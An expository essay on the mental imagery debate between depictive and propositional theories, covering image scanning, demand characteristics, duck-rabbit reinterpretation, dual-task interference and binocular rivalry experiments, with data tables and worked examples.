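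A common reply to Pylyshyn is that the clock task applies a different process to the same image, so the times should be expected to differ. He accepts this but argues that if people scan only when they imagine scanning, the instruction is enough to predict the result and the spatial medium adds nothing to the explanation. Kosslyn answered in 1994 that people can control how fast they scan but can't eliminate the effect of distance. That would be a real constraint, but Pylyshyn disputes that it exists.

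Scanning may not pass smoothly through the places between two points in an image. Many of Pylyshyn's participants said that they had not felt their attention move smoothly and had noticed objects along the way only if these mattered for the task. In 1999, he and Jonathan Cohen found that people are poor at judging the position of an imagined moving object while it crosses an empty region, for example in the dark. These findings weaken the depictive explanation, whose prediction that time increases linearly with distance depends on the focus crossing everything in between. Cooper found good evidence of intermediate states in mental rotation, so scanning and rotation may differ in this respect.

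If people produce the distance effect from what they know, others should be able to predict it. In 1980, Mitchell and Richman described the map experiment to people who did not do the scanning, and the times they estimated also increased with distance. Denis and Carfantan, however, found that people often predict imagery results wrongly. A correct prediction shows that participants could have produced the pattern without an array, but not that they did, because someone who really scans images may also know that farther places take longer to reach.

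Changing the stated distance is a more direct test. In 1979 Richman, Mitchell and Reznick found that people took longer to scan between two places on a map when the stated mileage was greater, even though the distance on the map was the same. An array that copied the map should have given the same times. A defender of the array could say that people stretched the image to fit the larger number, but then people's beliefs about the map determine the distances in the array, and the times no longer measure what they copied from the page. Giving the mileages also drew attention to distance, so some people may have guessed what the numbers were for.

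### Experimenters who expect a result

A participant's guess about the purpose of an experiment can affect the result even if the participant knows nothing useful about maps or looking. In 1962 the psychologist Martin Orne defined demand characteristics as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Demand Characteristics in Imagery Experiments*. These cues include campus rumors, how researchers recruit people, the experimenter's behavior and the procedure itself. For example, people who take the same test twice with a treatment in between will realize that the researchers expect a change. Orne thought that most participants want to help and will try to produce the result they think the experimenter hopes for.

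The risk that expectations will distort the results depends on the task. Someone who wants to please a memory researcher can't remember more words just by wanting to. But in the island experiment only the student could tell when the speck had arrived, so a student who expected long distances to take longer could have waited longer before reporting it.

In a 1978 meta-analysis of 345 studies, Rosenthal and Rubin found overwhelming evidence that experimenters' own expectations are also related to what their participants do, according to a report from the National Academies Press.

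In 1983, Margaret Intons-Peterson tested whether experimenters' expectations influence the results of imagery research. Participants scanned a map, rotated a figure, and did a task that measures the visual angle an image can fill. They did each task once with an image and once with the real stimulus in front of them. She recruited assistants to run the tests. She told half of them that people would do better with images and the other half that people would do better with the real stimulus, and gave each group a plausible reason. All the assistants read the same written instructions aloud, and she warned them not to reveal what they expected.

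On all three tasks, participants did better in whichever condition their assistant expected to produce better results. Videotapes eventually showed that the assistants had caused this by unintentionally reading the instructions more slowly and clearly for that condition.

These results are worrying for studies that compare imagery with perception, because a difference in average speed between the two could come from how the experimenter reads the instructions. But people may do better after clear instructions because they understand the task better, so the results don't show that participants guessed a hypothesis and tried to confirm it.

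The results also have little bearing on the distance effect. Kosslyn and Jolicoeur (1985), in *Is time to scan visual images due to demand characteristics?*, pointed out that Intons-Peterson's participants took longer to scan longer distances whatever their assistants expected. An expectation about imagery in general might add 200 milliseconds to every trial, which would raise the line relating time to distance without changing its slope. To explain the slope, an expectation would have to add more time to long distances than to short ones, and Intons-Peterson had given her assistants no expectation about distance.

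Kosslyn and Jolicoeur manipulated experimenters' expectations by giving them false predictions about how scanning time would vary with distance. Times still increased with distance, which is good evidence that experimenters don't create the effect by passing on their expectations. But this doesn't count against Pylyshyn's explanation, because participants know that it takes longer to look across a greater distance, whatever the experimenter believes.

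As a precaution, Kosslyn usually interviewed people afterwards and asked what they thought the experiment was about. None of the students in the island experiment said they had suspected the hypothesis, even when he explained it. Orne had already described two problems with such interviews. People may have had an idea that influenced them but was too vague to put into words. They may also realize that the experimenter would prefer them not to have guessed, and play down what they had worked out.

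### Arrows and dots

In 1982, Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker designed a task whose instructions did not mention images or scanning. Participants saw a pattern of four dots, which then disappeared. An arrow appeared at an unexpected place in the blank field, and they had to decide as quickly as possible whether it pointed to where a dot had been. Cedrus' *Spontaneous Imagery Scanning in Mental Extrapolation* explains that the aim was to rule out the possibility that people were relying on their knowledge of physical motion.

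Response times increased linearly with the distance from the arrow to the dot, at a slope close to that in earlier scanning experiments. Expectancy is a poor explanation for this, since participants had no obvious reason to think the researchers were interested in distance. In a 1984 follow-up, the researchers described the task to other people, who could not predict the pattern.

Tacit knowledge does not easily explain this result either. In the island experiment, students knew where both places were and could wait for a suitable time before pressing the button. In the arrow task, people first have to find out whether there is a dot in line with the arrow. If they worked that out by some other method, they would then have to delay their answer in proportion to the distance, despite being asked to answer quickly. It is much more likely that finding a distant dot really takes longer.

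Pylyshyn proposed that participants were using vision instead. The arrow was on a screen, and people are good at keeping track of locations on a visible surface, even a blank one, and at judging whether things line up. Participants could have moved their attention across the screen from the arrow to the remembered location. The distances would then be on the screen, so the mind would not need an inner space to contain them.

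The 1984 follow-up dealt with part of this objection. People closed their eyes and heard the position of each arrow as coordinates, and their response times still increased with distance. Pylyshyn replied that these times were much longer than usual scanning times. He suggested that people imagined extending the arrow because that is what they would do with a ruler and a real page. But he argued that a line in thought can't run into a dot, so people must reach the answer in some other way, without being aware of it. His account therefore gives a reason for imagining a growing line, but doesn't explain how people get the right answer or why this takes longer for distant dots.

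The array alone doesn't explain the distance effect either. A program could store the dots as coordinates, extend the line from the arrow one centimeter at a time, and check after each step whether it had come close to a stored dot. This would produce the distance effect from a list of numbers. Another program could calculate the direction from the arrow to each dot in a single step, and would take the same time at any distance. The experiment is evidence that people use a gradual process, whatever the format of the representation.

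People don't always have to scan a mental image to judge whether an arrow points at a dot they saw earlier. Finke and Pinker found in 1983 that people scanned only when they could not predict where the arrow would be. If they saw its location early enough, they presumably had time to work out the directions to the dots in advance.

### Two tasks, two kinds of scanning

For more than twenty years, psychologists treated the map task and the arrow task as two measures of the same thing. In *Different cognitive processes in two image-scanning paradigms* (2006), Borst, Kosslyn and Denis gave both tasks to the same people, with the same pattern of five colored dots. In the map task, people heard two colors and imagined a small spot moving from one dot to the other. In the arrow task, they judged whether an arrow pointed at a place where a dot had been. The experimenters told participants only that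 the study concerned visual perception and memory.

Times rose with distance in both tasks in all three experiments, each with 16 participants. The table gives the average extra time per centimeter.

| Experiment | Spot moving between dots | Arrow and dots | Spot moving from the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 52 | not tested |
| 2 | 76 | 52 | 68 |
| 3 | 88 | 31, 37 and 48 | not tested |

*Milliseconds per centimeter. Experiment 3 had three versions of the arrow task, from easiest to hardest.*

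If both tasks depend on one scanning process, people who scan quickly in one should also scan quickly in the other. Borst and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's slopes in the two tasks in any experiment. They concluded that people transform the image when they imagine a moving spot but shift attention across it when they judge an arrow.

With only 16 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could easily have been missed. The correlation was 0.47 in the easiest version of the arrow task, but close to zero in the other two. The researchers also showed that people's response times were consistent, but consistent response times don't guarantee consistent slopes.

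The second experiment is more informative because it included a task in which an arrow always pointed at a dot and people imagined a spot traveling from one to the other. Slopes in this task correlated at 0.81 with slopes in the task where the spot moved between dots, but did not correlate with slopes in the ordinary arrow task, which also used arrows. So the correlated tasks were the two in which the experimenters had told people to imagine a moving spot.

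Borst and colleagues took this as a sign of a shared way of transforming images. But they had expected slopes in the moving-spot task to correlate with people's speed at mental rotation, another transformation, and found no correlation. Pylyshyn's account fits at least as well. If people choose how fast to imagine a spot moving, each person would probably choose a similar speed in both tasks, and that speed need not be related to how quickly they judge arrows. The results of the classic map task may therefore reflect how people imagine motion more than how they get information from an image when they aren't told how.

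The third experiment tested another possible explanation of the arrow results, that people take longer over distant dots because they have to judge the line more precisely. Seen from the tip of the arrow, a dot 6 millimeters wide takes up about 23 degrees at the shortest distance (1.5 centimeters) and about 2 degrees at the longest (15 centimeters). In the easiest version, the wrong arrows missed every dot by more than 65 degrees, so a rough judgment was enough. Response times still rose with distance (correlation 0.92), but the slope was shallower than in the harder versions, so part of the usual effect probably comes from the difficulty of the judgment.

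Other studies compared scanning with and without a visible display. Borst and Kosslyn (2008) found that people who scan quickly across visible displays also scan quickly across images, and that people scan more slowly when they have to form the image from long-term memory. They concluded that images and perceived scenes have similar representations. *Mental Imagery – Eyes Open and Shut*, a 2020 paper, reports that people scan faster when their eyes are open and they are attending to a scene than when their eyes are closed, and attributes this to attention moving over the scene itself. This supports Pylyshyn's objection to the original arrow task, but it does not explain why distance still matters when people's eyes are closed.

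People who have been blind from birth also show the distance effect, so vision alone can't explain it. *Theories of Mental Representation* mentions similar results for imagined songs, where people presumably take longer to move between points that are farther apart in a tune because they run through the notes in between.

### What a clean test would need

Borst and colleagues set two conditions for a scanning experiment that could answer the critics. Participants must not be able to infer that the researchers are interested in time and distance, and nothing in the task should suggest that they ought to imitate perception. The arrow task meets the first condition well and the second fairly well. Pylyshyn's objection about the screen adds a third condition, that nothing spatial should be in view, which the closed-eyes version also meets.

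None of these conditions shows whether people can avoid the distance effect when they try. An experimenter could test this by having people learn a map and then paying them for quick, correct answers about a detail of the second location that they had not thought about while learning, such as which side of the hut the door is on. The experimenter would tell half of them to jump straight to that location. A correct answer would show that they had retrieved the detail, so the experimenter would not have to rely on their word that they had arrived, and waiting would reduce their pay.

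If the people who tried to jump were still slower over long distances, it would be hard to say that they were only acting out a journey. If distance made no difference, they could still be using an array whose processes can go directly to any cell, but then the distances in the array would not explain why scanning takes time.

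## Finding new patterns in a mental image

In the map-scanning experiments, people knew both locations in advance and chose when to press the button, so they could have faked a success by waiting. Psychologists later tried a test that can't be faked this way, in which people have to find something in an image that they didn't know was there. The classic example uses the duck-rabbit, a line drawing that looks like a duck facing one way or a rabbit facing the other. People who have seen it only as a duck are asked to picture it afterwards and find the rabbit.

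The two theories seem to predict different results. The lines of the duck-rabbit drawing are the same whichever animal you see, so someone with an inner picture of it should be able to inspect the picture again and find the other animal. But a stored description like "duck facing left" fixes the interpretation and contains nothing about ears. Slezak (1992), in *When Can Visual images Be Re-Interpreted?*, argued that reinterpretation was therefore a better test than timing, because both theories could explain the same response times. He offered the test as a reply to Anderson's claim that behavior could not settle the dispute.

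### None from the image, all from the drawing

*Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery* (Finke, Pinker and Farah, 1989) describes early signs that people would find it hard to see new patterns in a mental image. In 1974 the psychologist Stephen Reed had people memorize patterns such as two overlapping triangles, one of them upside down, and then asked whether another shape was part of the pattern. They easily recognized a triangle but usually missed a parallelogram made from parts of both triangles. In a follow-up, people did much better when they could look at the pattern.

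In 1985, Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg tested whether people could reinterpret a mental image of the duck-rabbit. Participants practiced on other reversible figures, then saw the duck-rabbit for five seconds, which was meant to be too short for them to notice both animals. They formed an image of it and were told that it had a second interpretation. No one found it, even when the experimenters selected people with vivid imagery. When the participants then drew the figure from memory and looked at their drawings, all of them found the second animal, according to *Reinterpretation in visual imagery is possible without visual cues* (Kamermans, Pouw and colleagues, 2017).

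Chambers and Reisberg concluded that a mental image is fully interpreted from the start. Their drawing result makes this hard to accept in its simplest form. Someone who remembered only "duck" would draw an ordinary duck, which could rarely also be seen as a rabbit. The participants must have remembered much of the particular shape, but they could not use that memory to find the rabbit until they had drawn the shape on paper.

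### How to make an umbrella

Finke and colleagues never showed people the test patterns. They described each one in words, so nobody could have noticed a second interpretation while looking at it. One sequence, of a kind that researchers later gave to language models too, goes like this:

1. Imagine a capital D.
2. Turn it 90 degrees to the left.
3. Attach a capital J underneath.

After the D is turned, its straight side lies flat and its curve forms a dome above it. The J hangs from the flat side, so the whole figure looks like an umbrella, with the J's upright as the shaft and its hook as the handle.

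People might simply guess the answer. In an earlier experiment, people recognized that an N turned on its side is a Z, but Chambers and Reisberg objected that those people could have imagined one letter after another until one matched. Finke and colleagues therefore chose everyday objects, which are much harder to go through one by one than the alphabet. They also asked 12 students to guess after every step what the pattern would become. Nobody was right after the first step. After the second, three of the 72 guesses were right, all by students who had tried turning the pattern that becomes an hourglass.

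The students drew what they had imagined, which showed whether they had put the pattern together correctly. The table includes only the trials in which the pattern was correct.

| Pattern | Students who imagined it correctly | Named it at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 11 | 10 |
| Musical note | 9 | 8 |
| Hourglass | 10 | 2 |
| Pine tree | 8 | 1 |
| Yield sign or wine glass | 6 | 0 |
| Clock face | 4 | 0 |

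*Results from the third experiment by Finke and colleagues. Two more students named the hourglass one step early.*

The overall success rate was 48%, but the umbrella and the musical note accounted for 18 of the 21 discoveries at the last step. So the best-known example is also one of the easiest, and people often fail to recognize a pattern even when they have imagined it correctly.

The successes seem to depend on the imagined shape. In a similar experiment with different sequences, students named the intended object on 25 of the 43 trials where they had put the pattern together correctly, and on none of the 14 where they had it badly wrong. If they had been guessing from the words of the instructions, they should sometimes have been right even when they had the wrong shape in mind.

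Finke's group also asked students to imagine two familiar shapes superimposed and report anything new they found. Someone who imagines an X on top of an H might notice a butterfly or four right triangles. All 12 students found at least one new geometric shape, and nine found at least one new letter, number or recognizable object.

### Turning the duck around

Finding the rabbit requires more reinterpretation than finding the umbrella. People who follow the umbrella instructions imagine the dome at the top and the handle at the bottom, so they only have to recognize what the parts make. To get from the duck to the rabbit, they have to treat the back of the duck's head as the front of the rabbit's, and the duck's bill as the rabbit's ears.

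Peterson, Kihlstrom and colleagues (1992), in *Mental images can be ambiguous*, based four experiments on this distinction. They call a change in what the parts represent a "reconstrual", and a change in which side is the front or top a "reference-frame realignment". Reconstruals were common in imagery under all conditions. Realignments also occurred, particularly when people had a hint, either an explicit one or a practice figure that reverses in the same way as the test figure. Kamermans and colleagues cite success rates of 35% and 40% from this group's work, and note that Chambers and Reisberg's practice figures had required a different kind of change from the duck-rabbit.

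In another study, Ira Hyman and Ulric Neisser told people to look for a different animal and to treat the back of the head they had seen as the front of the new animal's head. With these hints, 11 of 20 people found the new animal.

A need for hints doesn't by itself distinguish mental images from pictures. In *Orientation and Experience in the Perception of Form*, Kihlstrom, Peterson and colleagues (2018) gave 149 American students five minutes to list everything they could see in a printed figure that resembles both a whale and a kangaroo. Every student saw the whale or a similar animal, but only 57% saw the kangaroo or something similar. People can therefore get stuck on one interpretation even while looking at a picture, although Chambers and Reisberg's participants did not when they looked at their own drawings.

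### Saying "la-la" to a duck

Brandimonte and Gerbino (1993), in *Mental image reversal and verbal recoding*, proposed another reason for the difficulty. They suspected that people silently name the drawing as soon as they see it and later form their image partly from the name. To prevent this, they had some people repeat "la-la" while looking at the duck-rabbit for two seconds, because saying irrelevant syllables makes it hard to say anything else to yourself.

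| Hint about the second interpretation | Silent | Saying "la-la" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 |
| Which side is the front | 1 | 7 |
| It is another animal | 4 | 13 |
| Both | 3 | 10 |

*Number of people, out of 20 in each group, who found the second animal in their image.*

The effect depended on when people spoke. In a further experiment, 21 of 40 people succeeded when they said "la-la" only while looking at the drawing, compared with five of 40 when they said it only while examining their image and five of 40 when they stayed silent. Saying the syllables made almost no difference to six-year-olds (eight of 20 succeeded, compared with seven in silence), which fits earlier evidence that young children rely less on names to remember what they see.

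Naming does not fully explain the failures, since more than half of those who said "la-la" without a hint still failed. When people had hints and looked for five seconds, the silent group did about as well as the "la-la" group (12 successes out of 20, compared with 13).

These large effects show that a verbal label can interfere with information about shape. The remaining information could be a picture or a set of propositions, because blocking words does not block propositions. Someone saying "la-la" could still store an abstract description of a rounded outline with two long projections on one side. The results fit Paivio's theory of separate verbal and nonverbal codes well, whatever the format of the nonverbal code.

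### Noticing it too early

In most of these experiments, people practiced on reversible figures before they saw the duck-rabbit, so some may have looked for a second animal while the drawing was still in view. The experimenters excluded anyone who reported seeing both animals, but others might have partly noticed the second one.

Slezak found signs of this problem. He designed figures that change identity when turned 90 degrees, such as a duckling that becomes a rabbit. People recognized the second interpretation at once when they turned the actual drawing. From memory, they initially found it for 35% of the figures, but nobody found it for the first figure they saw. When he kept the task secret until they had memorized every figure, they succeeded on only eight of 100 trials. Giving people three minutes to study one figure barely helped. They succeeded on two of 23 trials, even though their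 drawings were accurate. Many said the turned duckling was a duckling on its back.

Slezak's last experiment turned out differently. People memorized symmetrical shapes, each made of a numeral joined to its mirror image. The right half of a heart shape, for instance, was a 2. They weren't told the task until they had memorized all the shapes, yet they named the numeral on 65% of 54 trials when they imagined the right half alone. The rate was 50% for the first shape they tried, before they could have learned to expect numerals.

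Fred Mast and Stephen Kosslyn had people memorize a drawing of a young woman that becomes an old woman when turned upside down. Of 36 people who had not noticed the second face, 16 found it when they rotated the image in their minds. However, the participants could see fragments of the drawing while they tried. A control group who saw only the fragments did no better than chance at choosing the right interpretation from a list. The fragments alone were therefore not enough to reveal the second face, though participants may still have needed them.

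Kamermans and colleagues tested whether people could find a second interpretation of a figure in a mental image. Their 53 participants memorized three animal figures, two by sight and one by touch, before learning that such figures could have two interpretations. They then closed their eyes, mentally turned the image upside down and said what else it could be. In the condition that relied on a visual image alone, 11 of the 36 people (31%) who had reported only the upright interpretation beforehand found a second one.

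This experiment is the best evidence that people can reinterpret a whole figure from memory, but the success rate depended heavily on the figure. Six of nine people succeeded with a swan that becomes an elephant, but only five of 27 did with the other two figures. The experiment also had no group that tried to guess the second animal without an image, so a few of the 11 people who succeeded may have guessed correctly by luck.

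### Finding an M in a list

Finding new patterns in a mental image doesn't prove that the image is a picture. A program could store the turned D as a horizontal line with an arc above it, and the J as a vertical line with a hook at the bottom. It could then record that the J hangs from the middle of the horizontal line, and compare the whole description with its stored descriptions of objects. A dome on a shaft with a hook at the bottom would match its entry for an umbrella, although neither letter's description included anything about umbrellas.

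A harder case is a shape that cuts across the original parts. An X on top of an H contains an M, made of the H's two uprights and the upper half of the X. A description containing just the names "H" and "X" would be useless here. But suppose the program stores each line as a proposition about its endpoints:

```
LINE((0,0), (0,2))    left upright of the H
LINE((2,0), (2,2))    right upright of the H
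LINE((0,1), (2,1))    crossbar of the H
LINE((0,0), (2,2))    one stroke of the X
LINE((0,2), (2,0))    other stroke of the X
```

Only two of these entries, the uprights, are part of an M. But the program can calculate that the strokes of the X cross at (1,1), divide each stroke there, and trace a path from (0,0) up to (0,2), down to (1,1), up to (2,2) and down to (2,0), which is an M. The crossing is easier to find in an array, because both strokes fill the same cell as soon as the program draws them. That may be a reason for a mind to use arrays, but the discovery is possible without one.

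Finke and colleagues come close to making this point. They argue that recognizing something in perception just means representing its geometry and checking whether certain relations hold. For example, an A has two lines that form an upward-pointing angle and a third that joins them partway down. Their results show that images contain geometric information that people can use to reach a new interpretation. This is a conclusion about the content of images, and the list of endpoints contains the same geometric information.

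A failure to find the rabbit in a mental image of the duck-rabbit wouldn't show that there is no picture either. Finke and colleagues compare a mental image to a picture with a caption, which can be replaced if some process can still examine the picture. They also compare two machines that photograph a checkerboard and record which patterns they find. One then erases the photograph and the other keeps it. Only the second can search for a new pattern later, but it would fail too if it couldn't feed the stored photograph back into its pattern detector. Finke's group thought something like this might explain failures to reverse the duck-rabbit. The process that assigns a front to the figure may occur too early in vision for a remembered image to reach it, or parts of the image may fade before the whole can reverse.

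### What the test can still decide

The test rules out the view that an image is only a label or a category, because the meanings of "D" and "J" don't suggest an umbrella. But this objection doesn't apply to Hinton's structural descriptions, which already contained angles and the relations between parts.

Slezak first compared the failures in his experiments to the famous experiment that found no trace of the ether, the medium physicists thought carried light. He later accepted that no single experiment could be decisive, because a theorist can always blame a failed prediction on another assumption. He also argued that successes need not count against tacit knowledge, because people may reach the answer by problem-solving. Pylyshyn grants that people seem to notice the umbrella without thinking about it, but questions whether they recognize it visually. They may both be right. But if people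 can reason their way to a new interpretation from what they know, the tacit knowledge theory no longer predicts that they will fail, and that prediction was why the test seemed more decisive than timing experiments.

The results also pose a problem for the view that people inspect a mental image much as they inspect a drawing. Chambers and Reisberg's participants failed to find a new pattern in their image, but all of them then found it in a drawing they made from the same memory. Defenders of the array account can reply that images fade or that people have limited access to them, but they then have to predict which discoveries those limits will prevent.

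The difference between reconstruals and realignments is more informative than the overall success rate. An array alone doesn't explain why people find it harder to turn a duck around than to find a new use for its parts, because dots in an array have no front or back. The difficulty makes sense if the image includes a description that locates each part relative to the animal's front, since switching the front then means revising all the locations together. This favors including such a description in any account of the duck-rabbit, whether it is the whole image or, as in Tye's theory, something attached to an array.

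## Interference between imagining and perceiving

In Kosslyn's theory, people form images in the same visual buffer that they use for seeing. If so, imagining and seeing should sometimes interfere with each other. Psychologists test this by having people do two tasks at once. If both tasks draw on the same limited resource, performance should drop more than it does when the tasks don't share one.

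A slowdown alone proves little, because almost any second task is distracting and some are harder than others. A better design tests a visual and a verbal mental task with each of two ways of answering. If one way of answering is slower for the visual task and the other is slower for the verbal task, general difficulty can't explain the pattern.

### Pointing at letters on a page

The best-known experiment of this kind is by the psychologist Lee Brooks (1968). People memorized the outline of a block capital F, then went round its corners in their minds, answering "yes" for corners at the very top or bottom and "no" for the rest. Starting at the bottom left and going up, the correct answers for the ten corners are three yeses, six noes and a yes. People either spoke their answers or pointed to a Y or an N on each line of a sheet. The Ys and Ns were staggered, so people had to look for them.

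In the letter task, people took about 11 seconds on average to answer by speaking and about 28 by pointing. When they went through a memorized sentence and classified each word as a noun or not, pointing took about 10 seconds and speaking about 14. Brooks also had people do the letter task by tapping with one hand for yes and the other for no. This took about 14 seconds, so using the hands was not the main reason pointing was slow.

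Brooks concluded that recalling the letter and guiding a finger by sight use the same equipment somewhere in the nervous system, so people had to divide their attention between two visual tasks. His student Byrne explains this conclusion in *Item Concreteness and Spatial Location as Sources of Conflict Between Recall and Concurrent Visual Perception* (1972).

Dual coding theory suggests that concrete words should behave like the F. A 1971 experiment by the psychologist G. Atwood seemed to confirm this. Participants heard phrases that were either concrete (such as "nudist devouring a bird") or abstract. Right after each phrase, they saw or heard the number 1 or 2 and had to name the other number. Seeing the number hurt later recall of the concrete phrases, and hearing it hurt recall of the abstract ones. But Byrne reports that several attempts to repeat this result failed. He suspected that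 the phrases, unlike the F, didn't give people a layout to move around in.

In his first experiment, 24 students learned an ordered list of ten things on a farm. Half saw the things in a drawing as they heard the names, and half only heard the names. They then went through the list from memory, classifying each item as an animal or not, or as man-made or not, sometimes answering aloud and sometimes by pointing. The students who had seen the drawing took 3.2 seconds longer to point than to speak, and all 12 were slower when pointing. For the students who had only heard the list, the difference was 0.15 seconds. Pointing took about as long in both groups, so the drawing seems to have made people faster only when they answered aloud.

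In later experiments, Byrne found that the spatial arrangement of the items predicted interference, but their concreteness didn't. The interference also disappeared when the layout of the answers on the response sheet was compatible with the one people had learned. This is hard to explain if people simply run out of visual capacity, since they still had to look at the sheet and point. The interference seems to arise when someone has to think of one place while looking for another.

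### Where things are and how they look

Byrne asked colleagues how many desks there were in the room they shared. They all reported "going around" the room in their minds, but some denied seeing anything. He also cites patients with brain damage who could no longer picture the streets of their neighborhood but could still describe what their spouse looked like. Knowing where things are may therefore be partly separate from knowing how they look.

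Later experiments support this. In 1980 Alan Baddeley and Kenneth Lieberman had people remember a series of positions in an imagined grid. Following a moving sound while blindfolded disrupted their memory more than judging the brightness of a light did, although only the brightness task was visual. In 1991 Robert Logie and Clelia Marchetti found that moving an arm out of sight disrupted memory for locations, while looking at irrelevant pictures disrupted memory for shades of color.

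Brooks's result is therefore better evidence that the tasks share a spatial resource than that they share a visual one. Like whatever the blind students used to rotate letters by touch, that resource need not belong to vision. Likova (2013), in *A Cross-Modal Perspective on the Relationships between Imagery and Working Memory*, trained blindfolded people to draw faces and objects that they knew only from feeling raised lines. They explored the lines with the left hand and drew with the right, so they couldn't just repeat a movement. She argues that spatial structure doesn't depend on any one sense, and raises the possibility that imagery and short-term memory share a "screen" that is also independent of any particular sense.

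### Faint pictures and faint sounds

An experimenter who wants to show that imagery interferes with vision itself needs a task that depends on what people can see and hardly at all on where they must look. The oldest example is from 1910, when Cheves Perky, working in Titchener's laboratory at Cornell, asked people to stare at a spot on a screen and imagine an object there, such as a tomato or a banana. Without telling them, she projected a very faint picture of the object onto the screen from behind. People described the picture as though they had imagined it. Some were surprised that their banana was standing on end when they had been thinking of it lying flat.

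The Perky effect is the finding that people can mistake a faint picture for a mental image. Imagining may not have made the picture harder to see. Perky had told people to expect an image, so they had good reason to take whatever appeared for one.

Sydney Segal and Vincent Fusella dealt with this problem in 1970 by telling people about the signals. Participants imagined a sight or a sound and reported whether they had also detected a real signal, which was either a faint colored shape or a faint sound. On some trials there was no signal. This let the researchers separate people's sensitivity from their willingness to say yes, using a standard measure called *d*′:

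*d*′ = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

Hits are the proportion of signals that a person reports, and false alarms are the proportion of trials without a signal on which they report one. The function *z* converts each proportion into a position on a normal curve, and *d*′ is *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms). Suppose someone who isn't imagining anything has 84% hits and 16% false alarms. Their *d*′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. If imagining only makes them more cautious, they might have 69% hits and 7% false alarms, and their *d*′ is still about 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2. If their hits fall to 69% while their false alarms stay at 16%, *d*′ falls to about 1.5, which means they have become worse at telling whether a signal is present.

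Segal and Fusella found that imagining reduced sensitivity to signals, most of all when the image and the signal were both visual or both auditory. Brooks had found the same crossed pattern, but Segal and Fusella's task didn't require people to find their way around anything.

Imagining something can also help people see it. In 1985 Martha Farah had people imagine an H or a T while they tried to detect one of those letters in faint print. They did better when the imagined letter matched the printed one. A simple limit on capacity doesn't explain this, because imagining the matching letter should use as much of the visual system as imagining the other one.

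### Rival patterns

A more recent method uses binocular rivalry. If a person's left eye sees, for example, green vertical stripes while the right eye sees red horizontal ones, the person usually sees one pattern for a while and then the other, rather than a mixture. To study imagery, researchers ask someone to imagine one of the patterns, then briefly show both, one to each eye, and ask which one the person saw. If imagining the pattern had no effect, the person would see it on about half the trials.

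People in fact see the imagined pattern much more often than the other, according to a review by Pearson, Naselaris and colleagues (2015), *Mental Imagery: Functional Mechanisms and Clinical Applications*, of which Kosslyn is a co-author. A real picture has the same effect if it is faint. A strong picture, or one that stays on for a long time, has the opposite effect and makes its pattern less likely to dominate. So far, images have only helped their pattern, which is one reason the review describes imagery as a weak form of perception. (The review also cites reports that imagining movement makes a still scene seem to drift afterwards. That fits less well, since with real movement this illusion normally takes a long look.)

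Participants could report the pattern they imagined instead of what they saw. To check for this, researchers include trials with a fake display that mixes the two patterns, so a report of only one pattern would show that the participant wasn't describing the display. Attention to the imagined pattern could also explain the bias, but Pearson and colleagues report that the bias grows the longer people imagine a pattern, whereas paying attention to a pattern for longer doesn't increase its effect. Some changes to the procedure also weaken the effect of imagery but not that of attention.

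Tacit knowledge doesn't explain the bias very well either. Most people have never heard of binocular rivalry and wouldn't know how the bias should change over time, though they might guess that they are supposed to see what they imagined.

According to the review, a plain bright background also makes it harder to form a visual image. It disrupts short-term memory for visual material but not for verbal material, and only in people with strong imagery as measured by these methods. People with weaker imagery presumably remember the visual material in some other way, perhaps by describing it to themselves.

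### Anderson's reply about similar content

When Anderson wrote in 1978, many studies had already reported that two tasks interfere more when they involve the same sense or the same kind of material. Salthouse (1975), for instance, describes an earlier experiment of his in which people did a recognition task while holding something else in memory. Their performance suffered little or not at all when one task was verbal and the other spatial, and was worst when both were verbal or both were spatial. This pattern looks like evidence for separate verbal and spatial codes.

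Anderson replied that two visual items also have more content in common. Any two objects that people see have a color, a shape and a size, while a sight and a sound have no such features to confuse. Two visual memories could therefore interfere more even if the mind stored everything in one propositional code. He noted that the effect of using the same sense is strongest over short intervals. This fits his explanation, since people probably forget details of appearance quickly, and those are the details that two visual items are most likely to share. (He credits Kosslyn and Pomerantz with having noticed the same possibility.)

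Here is how the explanation might work for Brooks's letter. A person pointing to an answer has to hold two facts about location at once:

```
AT(NEXT-CORNER, UPPER-RIGHT)
AT(NEXT-ANSWER, LOWER-LEFT)
```

A process that looks for the next answer could easily retrieve the location of the corner by mistake and have to check again. A spoken "no" has no location, so nothing interferes with it. The explanation also fits Byrne's compatible response sheet, because mixing up the two entries doesn't matter if they give the same location. It can similarly explain why imagining an H helps people see an H.

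Anderson and a colleague found some evidence against separate codes. Memories of faces and of verbal descriptions interfered with each other, perhaps about as much as memories of the same kind did. But this doesn't rule out two codes, since codes with different formats could still compete for the same links in memory.

The effect of a bright background is harder for Anderson to explain. A plain field of light has no shape, edges or orientation, so its only obvious overlap with an image of stripes is brightness. It's easier to suppose that light occupies, or adds noise to, a part of the visual system that people need to form the image. A propositional theorist can accept this, but would then be attributing the interference at least partly to shared machinery, not just to similar content.

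### From a shared resource to a shared format

If people use part of the visual system to imagine things, one can conclude that images are depictive only by assuming that the visual system's own representations are depictive. Anderson points out that this assumption was part of what the two camps disagreed about. Pylyshyn held that perception produces a propositional description of the scene, as did Anderson in his earlier work with Gordon Bower. Paivio, Kosslyn and Pomerantz also identified an image with the product of perception, but thought that product was more like a picture. Both camps therefore expected imagining and perceiving to overlap. Roger Shepard, whose rotation experiments did much to support the picture view, acknowledged with Peter Podgorny that images and percepts could be equivalent without either being like a picture.

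Defenders of depiction can reasonably reply that the early stages of vision probably preserve much of the layout of light on the retina. If images reach those stages, they would probably have a layout too. But interference experiments don't show very precisely at which stage imagery and perception overlap, so both camps later took a strong interest in which brain areas imagery uses.

A program without an array can reproduce the rivalry results. Suppose it has one entry for vertical stripes and one for horizontal stripes. When both patterns appear, each entry gets a random strength between 0 and 10, and the program reports the stronger one. It will report vertical half the time. Suppose also that imagining vertical stripes for a few seconds adds 1 to the vertical entry. The program will then report vertical on about 60% of trials. If imagining them for longer adds 2, the figure rises to 68%.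 A bright background could reduce the amount that imagining adds. The program uses the same entries for imagining and perceiving, although the entries are not pictures.

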